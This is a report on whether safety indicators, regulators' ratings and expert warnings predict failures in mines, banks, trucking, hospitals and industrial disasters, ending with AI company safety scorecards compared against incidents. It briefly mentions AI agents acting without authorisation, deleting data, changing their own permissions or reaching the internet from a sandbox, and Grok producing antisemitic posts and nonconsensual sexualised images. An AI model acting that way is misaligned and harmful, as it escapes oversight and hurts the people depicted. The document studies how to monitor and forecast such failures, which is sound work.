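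A warning from the model is a much better indicator than a safety team's lack of power to delay a release, which the previous section assumed was true of 90 percent of failing companies and 40 percent of the rest. But when breaches are rare, most of the model's warnings would still be false alarms. If 2 percent of organisations have a serious breach in a year, the model would flag 18 of the 20 victims among 1,000 organisations, along with 98 that had no breach, so about 16 percent of its warnings would be correct. The incident reports are also incomplete, because some organisations never discover a break-in or admit to one.

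Outsiders can also score software projects with the OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that checks 18 security practices in open-source projects and gives each practice a score from 0 to 10. The practices include protecting important branches of the code and, according to *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025), having a clearly defined licence. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) explains that the overall score is a weighted average, in which critical practices have a weight of 10, high-risk ones 7.5, medium-risk ones 5 and low-risk ones 2.5. The tool leaves out any practice for which it finds no conclusive evidence, so the missing evidence doesn't lower the project's score.

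When the researchers compared the scores with the number of vulnerabilities reported in each package, their models explained only about 9 to 12 percent of the variation. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities. Popular packages tend to be better run, and they also attract more people who look for flaws, so a count of reported flaws partly measures how hard people have searched. The result therefore doesn't show that good practice makes software less secure. An AI company that invites outside testers would look worse on such a count than one that turns them away.

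### What could carry over to AI developers

The first obstacle is the small number of AI companies. A researcher who compared ten of them would need a correlation of at least 0.63 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The nuclear survey's correlation with the next year's emergency shutdowns was 0.27 in size, so an equally strong indicator would probably fail that test in a sample of ten. *Utilizing construction safety leading and lagging indicators to measure project safety performance* (2019) similarly concludes that studies covering many employers are more likely to have enough data to show an association, while a single employer can use its figures to follow trends.

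Researchers could instead compare teams within one company, and the Vista study shows that comparisons within a company can find strong relationships. For example, an AI company with 200 teams that run software agents could score each team's practices in one quarter and count the unauthorised actions by that team's agents in the next. It would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.2. The result would show which teams are likely to have trouble, but not whether the company is safer than its competitors, because all the teams share the same senior managers and mostly the same models.

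The construction study suggests that the company could list the dangerous things each team's agents can do, such as deleting customer data or changing their own permissions, and record the share that have a direct control. A backup that the agents cannot reach would count as a direct control because it works even if an agent misreads its instructions, but an instruction to be careful would not. The evidence from 23 construction companies is too weak to show that this score would predict harm, but the company could find out within a few months whether it does.

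Counting near misses could also work if the company defines in advance which events staff must record, as the mines did. An agent that reaches the open internet from a sandbox leaves a trace in the logs, much as a roof fall leaves a pile of rock. If staff were instead asked to report "anything concerning", the count would depend on how safe they felt speaking up. Higher counts could then predict fewer failures rather than more, as they did in aviation.

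A staff survey looks less promising as a forecast. There is some evidence that a survey's predictive value fades within months even at chemical plants, where equipment lasts for decades, and AI developers replace their leading models about that often. Surveying staff shortly before each major release would make more sense than surveying them once a year. The company should also check whether the survey improves on a forecast based on the previous quarter's incidents, because a new indicator that doesn't is of little use. Hardly any of these studies made that comparison.

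Liu's method needs the least adaptation, because outsiders can scan AI companies' networks like anyone else's. It would give some indication of the risk that intruders steal a model, but there is no reason to think it would help predict what the model does.

There is little evidence that safety indicators predict disasters. *A literature review on safety performance indicators* (Bellamy and Sol, 2012) reported that research had not yet found significant quantitative links between safety measures and outcomes for major hazards. The later studies covered here do little to change that conclusion. Most of them test whether indicators predict events that an organisation has every month, and the only direct test on near-disasters, by Kvalheim and colleagues, was inconclusive. An AI company could reasonably use such indicators to reduce how often its agents delete the wrong files, but not as proof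 that a catastrophe is unlikely.

### The studies compared

| Study | What researchers measured | What they tried to predict | How far ahead | How strongly it predicted | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorio and colleagues | Near misses at 24,910 US mines | Fatal events | The next year | Odds 3 percent higher for each near miss | Rare, but mostly single deaths |
| Yorio and colleagues | Injuries at the same mines | Fatal events | The next year | Odds 2 to 4 percent higher for each milder injury, nothing for disabling ones | Rare, but mostly single deaths |
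| Kongsvik and colleagues | Safety climate on 28 offshore installations | Oil and gas leaks | 12 months | Better than technical indicators | Frequent precursor of disaster |
| Kvalheim and colleagues | Safety climate before three offshore close calls | Major close calls | About a year | One installation in three stood out | Near-disaster |
| Bergman and colleagues | Safety climate at 42 chemical sites | Injuries beyond first aid and costly damage | 1 to 24 months | 10.8 percent of variation at one month, about 1 percent from five months | Frequent and moderate |
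| Survey of US nuclear workers | Safety climate at 63 sites | Emergency shutdowns | The next year | Correlation of −0.27 | Frequent and contained |
| Lingard and colleagues | Safety talks, observations and audits on one project | Injury rate | Within a five-year project | Significant, but in both directions | Frequent and mostly minor |
| Bayona and colleagues | Share of high-energy hazards with a direct control | Serious injuries and deaths | 4 months | 3 percent fewer for each point | Uncommon and severe |
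| Bayona and colleagues | Quality of briefings before a job | Serious injuries and deaths | 4 months | About 7 percent more for each point | Uncommon and severe |
| *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators* | Safety measures at 261 contractors | Injury rate | Tested on other contractors, not a later period | Correlation of 0.73 | Frequent and mostly minor |
| Nagappan and colleagues | Who worked on each part of Windows Vista | Failures in that part | After release | Caught 84 percent, and 86 percent of warnings were right | Frequent and minor |
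| Liu and colleagues | 258 signs visible from outside a network | Security incidents | Months | Caught 90 percent, with false alarms for 10 percent of the rest | Uncommon, of varying severity |
| *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* | 18 security practices in open-source packages | Reported vulnerabilities | Not a timed forecast | About 9 to 12 percent of variation, with more reports for better scores | Frequent flaws, not attacks |

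## Whether experts who judged an organisation foresaw its failures

A survey score or a near-miss count measures one feature of an organisation, but an experienced inspector can assess the whole organisation, including features that nobody has measured, and say how worried its owners should be. If such judgements are reliable, a regulator could send experts into AI companies now instead of waiting for researchers to validate an indicator.

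Regulators routinely rate thousands of banks, truck companies and hospitals, and researchers have compared some of these ratings with what happened next, so they can count both the failures that were foreseen and the false alarms. In some well-known cases, someone assessed an organisation shortly before it had a disaster. These cases are closer to what people would want from an expert on AI safety, but they can't show how often such experts are right.

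### Bank examiners

American supervisors examine most banks on site every 12 or 18 months. Under the CAMELS system, they rate each bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, then give it an overall rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) compares these confidential ratings with the record of failures from 2000 to 2023, when about 550 of some 10,000 banks failed.

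Supervisors rated banks 1 or 2 about 89 percent of the time, and banks with these ratings almost never failed in the next three years. The failure rate was 6 percent for banks rated 4 and 30 percent for those rated 5.

The researchers compared forecasts over different periods using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bank that later failed had a higher forecast risk than a randomly chosen bank that survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect forecast gives 1. Forecasts that used the ratings and the bank's age scored 0.96 for failures within a year, 0.76 for failures two to three years ahead and 0.66 for failures four to five years ahead.

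Even an AUC of 0.96 leaves many false alarms, because bank failures are rare. In a typical year, about 29 of every 10,000 banks fail. A cut-off that catches three-quarters of them also flags just under 1 percent of the other banks, giving about 22 correct warnings and up to 100 false ones. A looser cut-off would catch about 26 of the 29, with roughly 500 false alarms.

Supervisors also have an advantage over an outside expert, since they usually decide when a bank closes. Correia and colleagues stress in a revised version of the paper that failures typically result from these decisions. A rating of 5 is therefore partly a forecast and partly a sign of what the supervisor may soon do.

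Whether a bank failed in the 2008 financial crisis depended partly on who examined it. Some banks alternated between federal examiners and state examiners, who tend to be more lenient, so chance largely decided which of them faced a strict examiner as the crisis began. In this natural experiment, strict supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, a large effect given that only 3.4 percent of the banks in the sample failed.

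It is also unclear how much the examiners' view of management contributed to their success. As banks approached failure, the ratings that worsened most often were those for capital, assets and earnings. A model that used only published accounts and the bank's age scored 0.94 over one year, nearly as good as the ratings, and 0.78 over four to five years, clearly better than the ratings. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which uses records going back to 1863, likewise found that simple accounting figures make bank failures highly predictable.

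Bank Director's *Examiners will dial back on management in ratings revamp* reports that in May 2026 American regulators proposed giving the management rating less weight and financial figures more. Examiners consider the board's oversight, pay policies and internal controls when they set the management rating, so the proposal is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict accidents from how a company is run.

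But the accounts are this informative only because examiners check them. A bank that an examiner had visited in its last year had a 30 percent chance of afterwards revising its reported equity downwards and a 2 percent chance of revising it upwards. If the visits stopped, banks could hide more of their losses and the model's predictions would probably get worse. AI companies publish nothing like a bank's quarterly accounts, and no examiner corrects what they do publish.

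The ratings were particularly poor at reflecting the risk of rapid growth. Banks whose lending had grown fastest over three years were the most likely to fail in the next five, but their ratings were only slightly worse than those of other banks. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may underestimate the risks of a boom, or may find it politically difficult to restrain a bank that seems to be doing well. An inspector would be tempted to rate a fast-growing AI company too favourably for the same reasons.

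Silicon Valley Bank had an overall rating of 2, meaning satisfactory, before it collapsed in March 2023. Such a high rating is unusual for a failing bank. Only 7 percent of failing banks' ratings in their final year were a 1 or a 2. The Federal Reserve's review of the collapse found that, despite this rating, examiners had identified many problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

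### How fast a rating goes stale

Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, tested how long an examiner's judgement stays useful. They ranked 9,880 banks by the examiners' ratings each bank held at the end of 1987 and checked which banks failed between April 1988 and March 1990, finding 244 failures. For comparison, they built a model from seven figures in the banks' accounts, such as equity and overdue loans, fitted it to earlier failures, and used it to forecast failures over the same two years.

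The table shows the share of failures that occurred among the worst-rated 10% of banks, or among the 10% with the worst model forecasts. The first four rows overlap because each adds older ratings to the row above.

| Date of the figures behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89 percent | 87 percent |
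| Last two quarters of 1987 | 4,529 | 88 percent | 87 percent |
| Last three quarters of 1987 | 6,358 | 78 percent | 85 percent |
| All of 1987 | 7,872 | 73 percent | 86 percent |
| 1986 or earlier | 2,008 | 59 percent | 95 percent |

Banks that examiners had not visited for over a year may have differed from the rest, so the fall from 89 to 59 percent might not be due only to the age of the ratings. But the model caught 95 percent of the failures in that group, so they were not unusually hard to foresee. The most likely explanation is that the banks had changed since they were last rated.

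Cole and Gunther found similar results for other two-year periods between 1988 and 1992. After that there were too few failures to analyse, with only 41 in 1993. They thought a model like theirs needs 50 to 100 failures to forecast accurately.

### Scores for truck companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) scores American truck and bus companies in seven categories, such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance. A formula produces the scores, but much of the data comes from roadside inspectors. Each score is a percentile that ranks the company against others with a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes.

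For *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), the Government Accountability Office recalculated the scores of nearly 315,000 companies from two years of data and then counted their crashes over the next 18 months. The scores classed 7,201 companies as high risk, and 39 percent of these had a crash. The high-risk companies were 2.3 percent of the total and had 10.5 percent of the crashes.

As a group they were more dangerous, with 8.4 crashes per 100 vehicles, about two and a half times the average for all the companies. The scores were much less reliable for any single company, because two-thirds of companies had fewer than four vehicles and inspectors seldom saw them. One extra violation changes the violation rate 20 times as much for a company with five inspections as for one with 100. Among companies with a score for unsafe driving, the formula flagged 96 percent of those with one vehicle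 and about 15 percent of those with 26 to 50.

GAO tried scoring only companies with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category. This version flagged 6,007 companies, and 67 percent of them crashed. That share was much larger than before, but the crash rate per vehicle was no higher. GAO's figures imply that the average flagged company now had about 46 vehicles instead of 21, and a company with more vehicles is more likely to have at least one crash. The stricter rule did not find companies that drove more dangerously, but it made better use of inspectors' time because it pointed them to companies with nearly twice as many crashes in total.

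Many of the violations that inspectors recorded were also poor predictors of crashes. GAO examined about 750 regulations and found that 593 of them had each been broken by fewer than 1 percent of companies, which was too few to test. Only two violations had a substantial and reliable relationship with crashes in every test. In two categories, driver fitness and controlled substances, the companies that the formula flagged had fewer crashes per vehicle than the companies it did not flag.

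In *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024), the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) announced a revised method that would combine 959 violations into 116 groups, weight each as 1 or 2 instead of from 1 to 10, and fold the troublesome drugs and alcohol category into unsafe driving. The agency expects the companies it flags to have 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, 10 percent more than under the old method. The national rate is 5.00. The agency had rejected a more elaborate statistical model that the National Academy of Sciences recommended, according to FCCR's *FMCSA Drops IRT in Proposed Changes in Identifying Unsafe Motor Carriers*.

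FMCSA has been slow to adopt the revised method. Its *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), updated in June, still describes the seven old categories, and FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* lists the overhaul as pending. FMCSA defends the existing scores with a 2014 test in which companies flagged in at least one category had a crash rate 79 percent higher than those with no flags. GAO's results are compatible with this, since a score can be accurate for a group but misleading when used to judge one company. A 2015 law required FMCSA to remove freight companies' percentiles from its public website, but bus companies' percentiles remain there.

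### Risk scores for English hospitals

The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, introduced Intelligent Monitoring in 2013 to help it decide which hospitals to inspect. The system combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and reports from whistleblowers. The regulator scored each indicator 0, 1 or 2, gave them all equal weight, and then sorted NHS trusts, the bodies that run the hospitals, into six bands of risk.

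*Intelligent Monitoring* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the results of 103 later inspections by large teams of specialists. Trusts in the three safer bands did slightly worse than those in the three riskier bands. Inspectors gave one of the two lower ratings, "Requires improvement" or "Inadequate", to 43 of the 53 trusts in the safer bands (81 percent) and 39 of the 50 in the riskier bands (78 percent).

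The scores were a little better for identifying the worst trusts. Inspectors gave an "Inadequate" rating to 6 of the 27 trusts in the riskiest band and 7 of the other 76. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and a regulator that inspected only the riskiest band would have missed 7 of the 13 inadequate trusts.

Unlike bank failures, poor ratings were common, so there was little to gain from choosing which trusts to inspect. Predicting a poor rating for every trust would have been correct about 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the risk bands.

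Griffiths and colleagues compared the scores with inspectors' opinions rather than with harm to patients, so a mismatch may mean that the inspectors were wrong. *Accounting for failure* reports that trust managers had complained about the calibre of an earlier regulator's part-time reviewers, and that hospitals gave visitors special treatment. Combining 150 indicators may also hide a strong signal among many weak ones. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that a separate system, which tracks deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures, helped trigger the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, where inquiries later found severe failings in emergency care.

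*Wisdom of patients* recounts that the regulator's previous tool combined even more data, and that critics complained its information was outdated and poor in quality. An AI regulator that wants a single risk score for each company should therefore check whether that score predicts any better than its best two or three parts.

### Warnings that proved right

In late 2004 the manager of BP's Texas City refinery hired the Telos Group, a consulting firm, to study the site's safety culture. The consultants collected more than 1,000 questionnaires and interviewed over 100 people. In January 2005 they reported an "exceptional degree of fear" of catastrophic accidents, and wrote that they had never seen a site where so many hourly workers felt they could die that day. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months, and the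 explosion happened that March.

The consultants had fresh evidence and could compare the refinery with other sites they had studied. However, three workers had already died there in 2004, so expecting another death took less foresight than it may seem. BP also couldn't learn from a study of culture which unit was dangerous. Managers could have taken the report seriously and started to rebuild trust with the workforce without moving the trailers away from the stack.

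Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber's self-driving car unit, emailed a more specific complaint to senior colleagues on 13 March 2018. He wrote that the company's test cars were routinely in accidents that caused damage, and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He also wrote that the operators who were supposed to take over from the software often lacked proper training and rarely lost their jobs for repeated bad driving. He recommended using fewer cars and putting a second person back in each one. The news site The Information published the email that December.

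Five days after Miller sent it, an Uber test car with one operator hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the operator had been looking at her phone. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The board named Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its inadequate safety culture as contributing causes. Miller had identified the human safeguard that failed, though he had not predicted how the software would fail.

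Also in March 2018, members of a Marine Technology Society committee on crewed submersibles drafted a letter to Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, a company that planned to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. More than three dozen people from the industry signed it. They objected that OceanGate was not having its submersible, *Titan*, certified by an independent body, and warned that its experimental approach could have consequences "from minor to catastrophic". They asked the company at least to let an outside certifier witness its tests. The committee's chair, Will Kohnen, later said Rush had told him that industry standards stifled innovation.

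*Titan* imploded in June 2023, killing Rush and four others. In August 2025, US Coast Guard investigators reported that the deaths were preventable. They blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and a workplace where managers used the threat of dismissal to keep people from raising concerns. They also found that the company had not properly investigated signs of hull damage after a dive in 2022.

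The letter was right about certification, which was its main point. But its prediction covered everything from minor to catastrophic and gave no date, so it could hardly have been wrong. The experts were criticising how OceanGate decided that a hull was safe, and that had not changed by the time of the implosion. They cannot have been describing a flaw in the hull that imploded, because OceanGate fitted that hull after the letter.

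OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, had better access. He inspected *Titan* in January 2018 and reported that nobody had scanned the hull for flaws and that the viewport's maker would certify it only to 1,300 metres, while the *Titanic* lies at about 3,800 metres. After OceanGate dismissed him, he complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and the Coast Guard concluded that the government had missed an early chance to intervene.

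### Assessments that missed

In March 2010 the drilling company Transocean hired Lloyd's Register, a firm best known for inspecting ships, to assess safety culture on several of its rigs, including the *Deepwater Horizon*. Assessors spent several days aboard and questioned the crew. They judged the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management, and found that workers generally felt able to raise concerns that the rig's managers could settle. About a month later the well blew out, and the resulting explosion killed 11 people.

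The detailed findings were less reassuring than the overall judgement. According to the presidential commission on the disaster, 46 percent of the crew members surveyed thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Lloyd's Register also warned that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know" about hazards. On the night of the blowout, the crew and BP's supervisors misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well was not sealed. An executive who read the whole assessment, rather than only the reassuring summary, might have worried about this kind of mistake.

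The Norwegian case is a clearer example of experts failing to foresee an organisation's failures. In November 2004 gas escaped from a well under Statoil's Snorre Alpha platform in the North Sea and came up through the seabed around it. Most of the 216 people aboard left by helicopter, and those who stayed regained control of the well. Nobody was hurt, but a spark could have destroyed the platform. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority found serious failures at every stage of planning and carrying out the work on the well.

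Stian Antonsen, a Norwegian safety researcher, compared these findings with a survey of the platform's workers from the year before the blowout in *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* (2009). The survey had given a largely favourable picture of the safety culture, whereas the investigations described people who broke procedures and did not properly assess risks.

Workers may have answered honestly but by their own standards. If everyone on a platform takes the same shortcut, few of them will report rule-breaking in a questionnaire. Hindsight may also have made the investigators too harsh. They didn't examine a platform that had no accident, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap came from the survey.

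### Why warnings have no success rate

How well a written warning predicts disaster depends on how often experts also write warnings at organisations that have no disaster, which inquiries into disasters do not show. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 organisations had a disaster, and inquiries find that experts had written warnings at 18 of them. If experts also wrote warnings at 30 of the other 980, an organisation with a warning would have a 38 percent chance of disaster. If they wrote warnings at 600 of the 980, the chance would be only 3 percent.

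The share of warnings that prove right can't be calculated, because the total number of warnings is unknown. Inquiries have the legal power to search an organisation's emails, but they use it only after something has gone wrong. Miller's email, an unwelcome message from a manager who was about to leave, became public because someone died. If Uber's cars had run without a serious accident until the company withdrew them, the email would probably have stayed private.

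Successful warnings drop out of the record in the same way. If Uber had grounded its cars on 14 March, there would have been no death and no inquiry, and some people at the company would have thought that Miller had overreacted. Famous warnings are therefore nearly always ones that the recipients ignored, so organisations may listen to experts more than they appear to. Assessments that missed problems also drop out, since nobody goes back to check a favourable survey of a platform that never had a blowout.

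Whether a warning counts as a false alarm can also depend on when someone assesses it. *Titan* carried passengers to the *Titanic* several times in 2021 and 2022. Anyone who reviewed the industry's letter at the end of 2022, four years after it was written, could have concluded that its concerns were unfounded.

False alarms are documented where warnings are public. In October 2007 the bank analyst Meredith Whitney wrote that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend, and three months later it did. In December 2010 she told the television programme *60 Minutes* that there could be 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and states in the next year, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Defaults fell far short of that. An inquiry into Citigroup would have concluded that she had remarkable foresight, because it would have had no reason to look at her other forecasts.

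Company auditors must state publicly when they have substantial doubt that a company will survive another year, so researchers can count every warning. A 2013 review of this research by Carson, Fargher and colleagues reported that 80 to 90 percent of the American companies that received a warning did not fail in the following year, while 40 to 50 percent of those that went bankrupt had received none. The auditors had full access to the accounts and a legal duty to report their doubts. The false alarms do not necessarily show poor judgement, because a warning may push a company to raise money and survive. Even so, a safety expert who visits an AI company for a week is unlikely to do much better.

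### What the accurate judges had in common

Most of the experts who judged accurately had access to the organisation's workers, records or equipment. Telos questioned the refinery's workers, Miller saw Uber's damage reports and Lochridge inspected the submersible. But Lloyd's Register also had access to the rig, and the people who surveyed Snorre Alpha had access to its workforce, so access did not guarantee a good judgement. Access probably helps most when experts use it to check records and equipment as well as ask for opinions, as bank examiners do when they check a bank's accounts and make it correct them.

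The need for recent evidence has the strongest support, because Cole and Gunther studied thousands of banks and found that a bank's rating began to lose its value after about six months. Like a staff survey, an expert assessment of an AI company should therefore come shortly before each major release, and the assessors should print the date of their evidence next to the conclusion. Recent evidence isn't sufficient either, since Lloyd's Register visited the *Deepwater Horizon* only a month before the blowout.

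Specific claims are useful because other people can check them, although there is no good evidence that experts who make them are right more often. Uber's managers could have checked Miller's figure for February against the repair records in an afternoon, but they could not have settled whether the unit had a good safety culture that quickly. Specific findings also hold up better than overall ratings. At both Silicon Valley Bank and the *Deepwater Horizon*, the assessors recorded serious weaknesses and then gave a summary that made them easy to overlook.

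An AI company could test how well its own experts foresee failures by recording every serious warning from staff and outside assessors. Each record would include the date, the failure the person expects and how likely they think it is within a year. After a year, someone who had no part in the warnings would count how many came true and how many failures nobody had predicted, and note which warnings the company had acted on. If experts gave a 25 percent chance of failure in each of 40 warnings and about ten of those failures happened, the company would have reason to trust the next such estimate.

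## AI company scorecards and how they compare with later incidents

Several groups publish grades for AI companies' safety practices. These scorecards resemble bank examiners' ratings, except that the graders have no right to inspect the companies and work mostly from what the companies publish. If companies with better grades went on to have fewer incidents, the grades would be a useful leading indicator. Enough incidents became public in 2025 and 2026 to compare them with the grades, but the comparison is much harder to interpret than the one for banks.

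### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the broadest scorecards. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of what reviewers consider | Best grade |
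|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outsiders test a model before its release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | How the company's main model performs on safety tests | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether measurable thresholds trigger specific responses | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | How the company monitors and controls models in internal use | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Whether staff can safely report concerns | B |
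| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes its standing instructions to the model | B+ |

The institute's staff drew on company documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts in machine learning and AI governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The reviewers judged companies against fixed standards, not against one another, and each chose how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

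Every domain counts equally, so an indicator usually matters more in a domain with few indicators than in one with many. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would make up about 4 percent of the overall score, and each of the ten information sharing indicators would make up less than 2 percent.

Two earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* allow a comparison over time. The summer 2025 edition covered evidence up to 24 June, and the winter 2025 edition covered evidence up to 8 November.

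| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

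The letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between the last two editions, but this took it just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the scorecard shows a drop to a C. (The report's own text still calls it a C+.)

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and then fell by more than half. The company may have changed that much, but the evidence, some of the indicators and part of the panel also changed. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the 0.38 gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores is larger than the usual disagreement between two reviewers.

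The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company that discloses little about its safety work is actually doing little. Some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all received an F, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

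### Grading a framework line by line

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the risk management nonprofit SaferAI, assesses only what companies promise in their published frameworks. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company says how much risk it is willing to accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. The paper scores each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider".

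Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent and the Emirati company G42 with 24 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A company that combined the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most of them could improve a lot by copying provisions from the others.

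Some of the lowest scores were for practices that accident researchers consider important. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. A zero means only that the company's framework doesn't mention the practice.

A company may also break the commitments in its framework. xAI had committed in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results. A draft of the framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking ability, and xAI left the limits out of the final version, which it published in August.

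A promise may do little good even if the company keeps it. For example, a company earns credit under SaferAI's criteria for setting a threshold, but the threshold could be too high to identify a dangerous model before release.

In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) rubric, which has only seven criteria, each graded from A to F. They did not apply it to any company. SaferAI's researchers object that a broad criterion such as "robustness" does not specify which practices would satisfy it. Sixty-five narrow criteria are easier to check, but they also make it easier to gain points with a long document that has few good ideas.

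### Policy, disclosure and conduct

SaferAI's rating and the GovAI rubric assess companies' written policies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University researchers first published in October 2023, measures disclosure, so a company could score well by publishing alarming test results in full. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers a wider range of practices, including safety research and model cards.

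The AI Safety Index mixes evidence about companies' policies, disclosures and practice. Its framework indicators cover policy, and most of its information-sharing indicators cover disclosure, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The risk assessment domain is meant to cover tests that companies have carried out, but reviewers learn about most of these tests from the companies. The index relies least on a company's own account when it uses its models' results on four outside benchmarks and, since 2026, the company's record of major incidents.

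An accident forecaster would most like to measure companies' conduct. Their policies and disclosures can still be useful indicators if careful companies write better policies and publish more. This kind of assumption needs checking, because the English hospital regulator's risk scores failed to predict poor inspection results.

### Why the rankings disagree

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's rating and the latest AI Safety Index.

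| Company | SaferAI's framework rating | Index grade for frameworks, 2026 | Index overall score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 percent | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33 percent | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21 percent | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 percent | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16 percent | D | 0.65 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Two random rankings of five companies would agree this closely about 4 percent of the time. However, the agreement is weaker evidence than this suggests because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its frameworks domain, as well as AI Lab Watch's records of companies' safety research. An error in the shared evidence would affect more than one scorecard.

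*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains why Meta did better there. Meta's framework describes specific ways a model could lead to catastrophe and makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

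Meta may have the more explicit policy while Google DeepMind does more safety work, but the one-percentage-point difference in SaferAI's rating could also be noise. A company's total would rise by slightly more than one point if it received 50 percent instead of 25 on three criteria of average weight, and the researchers accept that reasonable people could disagree about such marks.

The scorecards also assess policies from different dates. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34 percent based on the May 2025 version of its framework. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, so anyone who looked up the score that summer would have seen a rating of the old policy. The institute's reviewers criticised the new version for weakening an earlier commitment to pause.

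### Grok before and after its grades

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and praised Hitler. The Future of Life Institute published an edition of its scorecard that month, using evidence it had finished collecting two weeks before the incident. xAI received an F for risk assessment, which seems apt, but Zhipu AI and DeepSeek received the same grade. xAI's overall score was the fourth highest of seven. Someone using the overall scores to predict which company would have the next scandal would have picked DeepSeek, which scored lowest.

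The winter edition's grades matched later events more closely. In December 2025 it gave xAI the only F for current harms among eight companies. The next month, people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent. According to press reports cited by the Future of Life Institute, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X during one 24-hour period. Researchers estimated that it made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children. xAI at first blamed its users. On 15 January it announced technical restrictions, but investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

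This is the closest match between a grade and a later incident, but it is only one match, and a random guess among eight companies would have been right one time in eight. The grade also did not indicate what would go wrong, since none of the domain's seven indicators at the time specifically covered whether an image generator would undress real people. Four of the indicators were sets of benchmark results, and the other three covered privacy, the labelling of AI output, and protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

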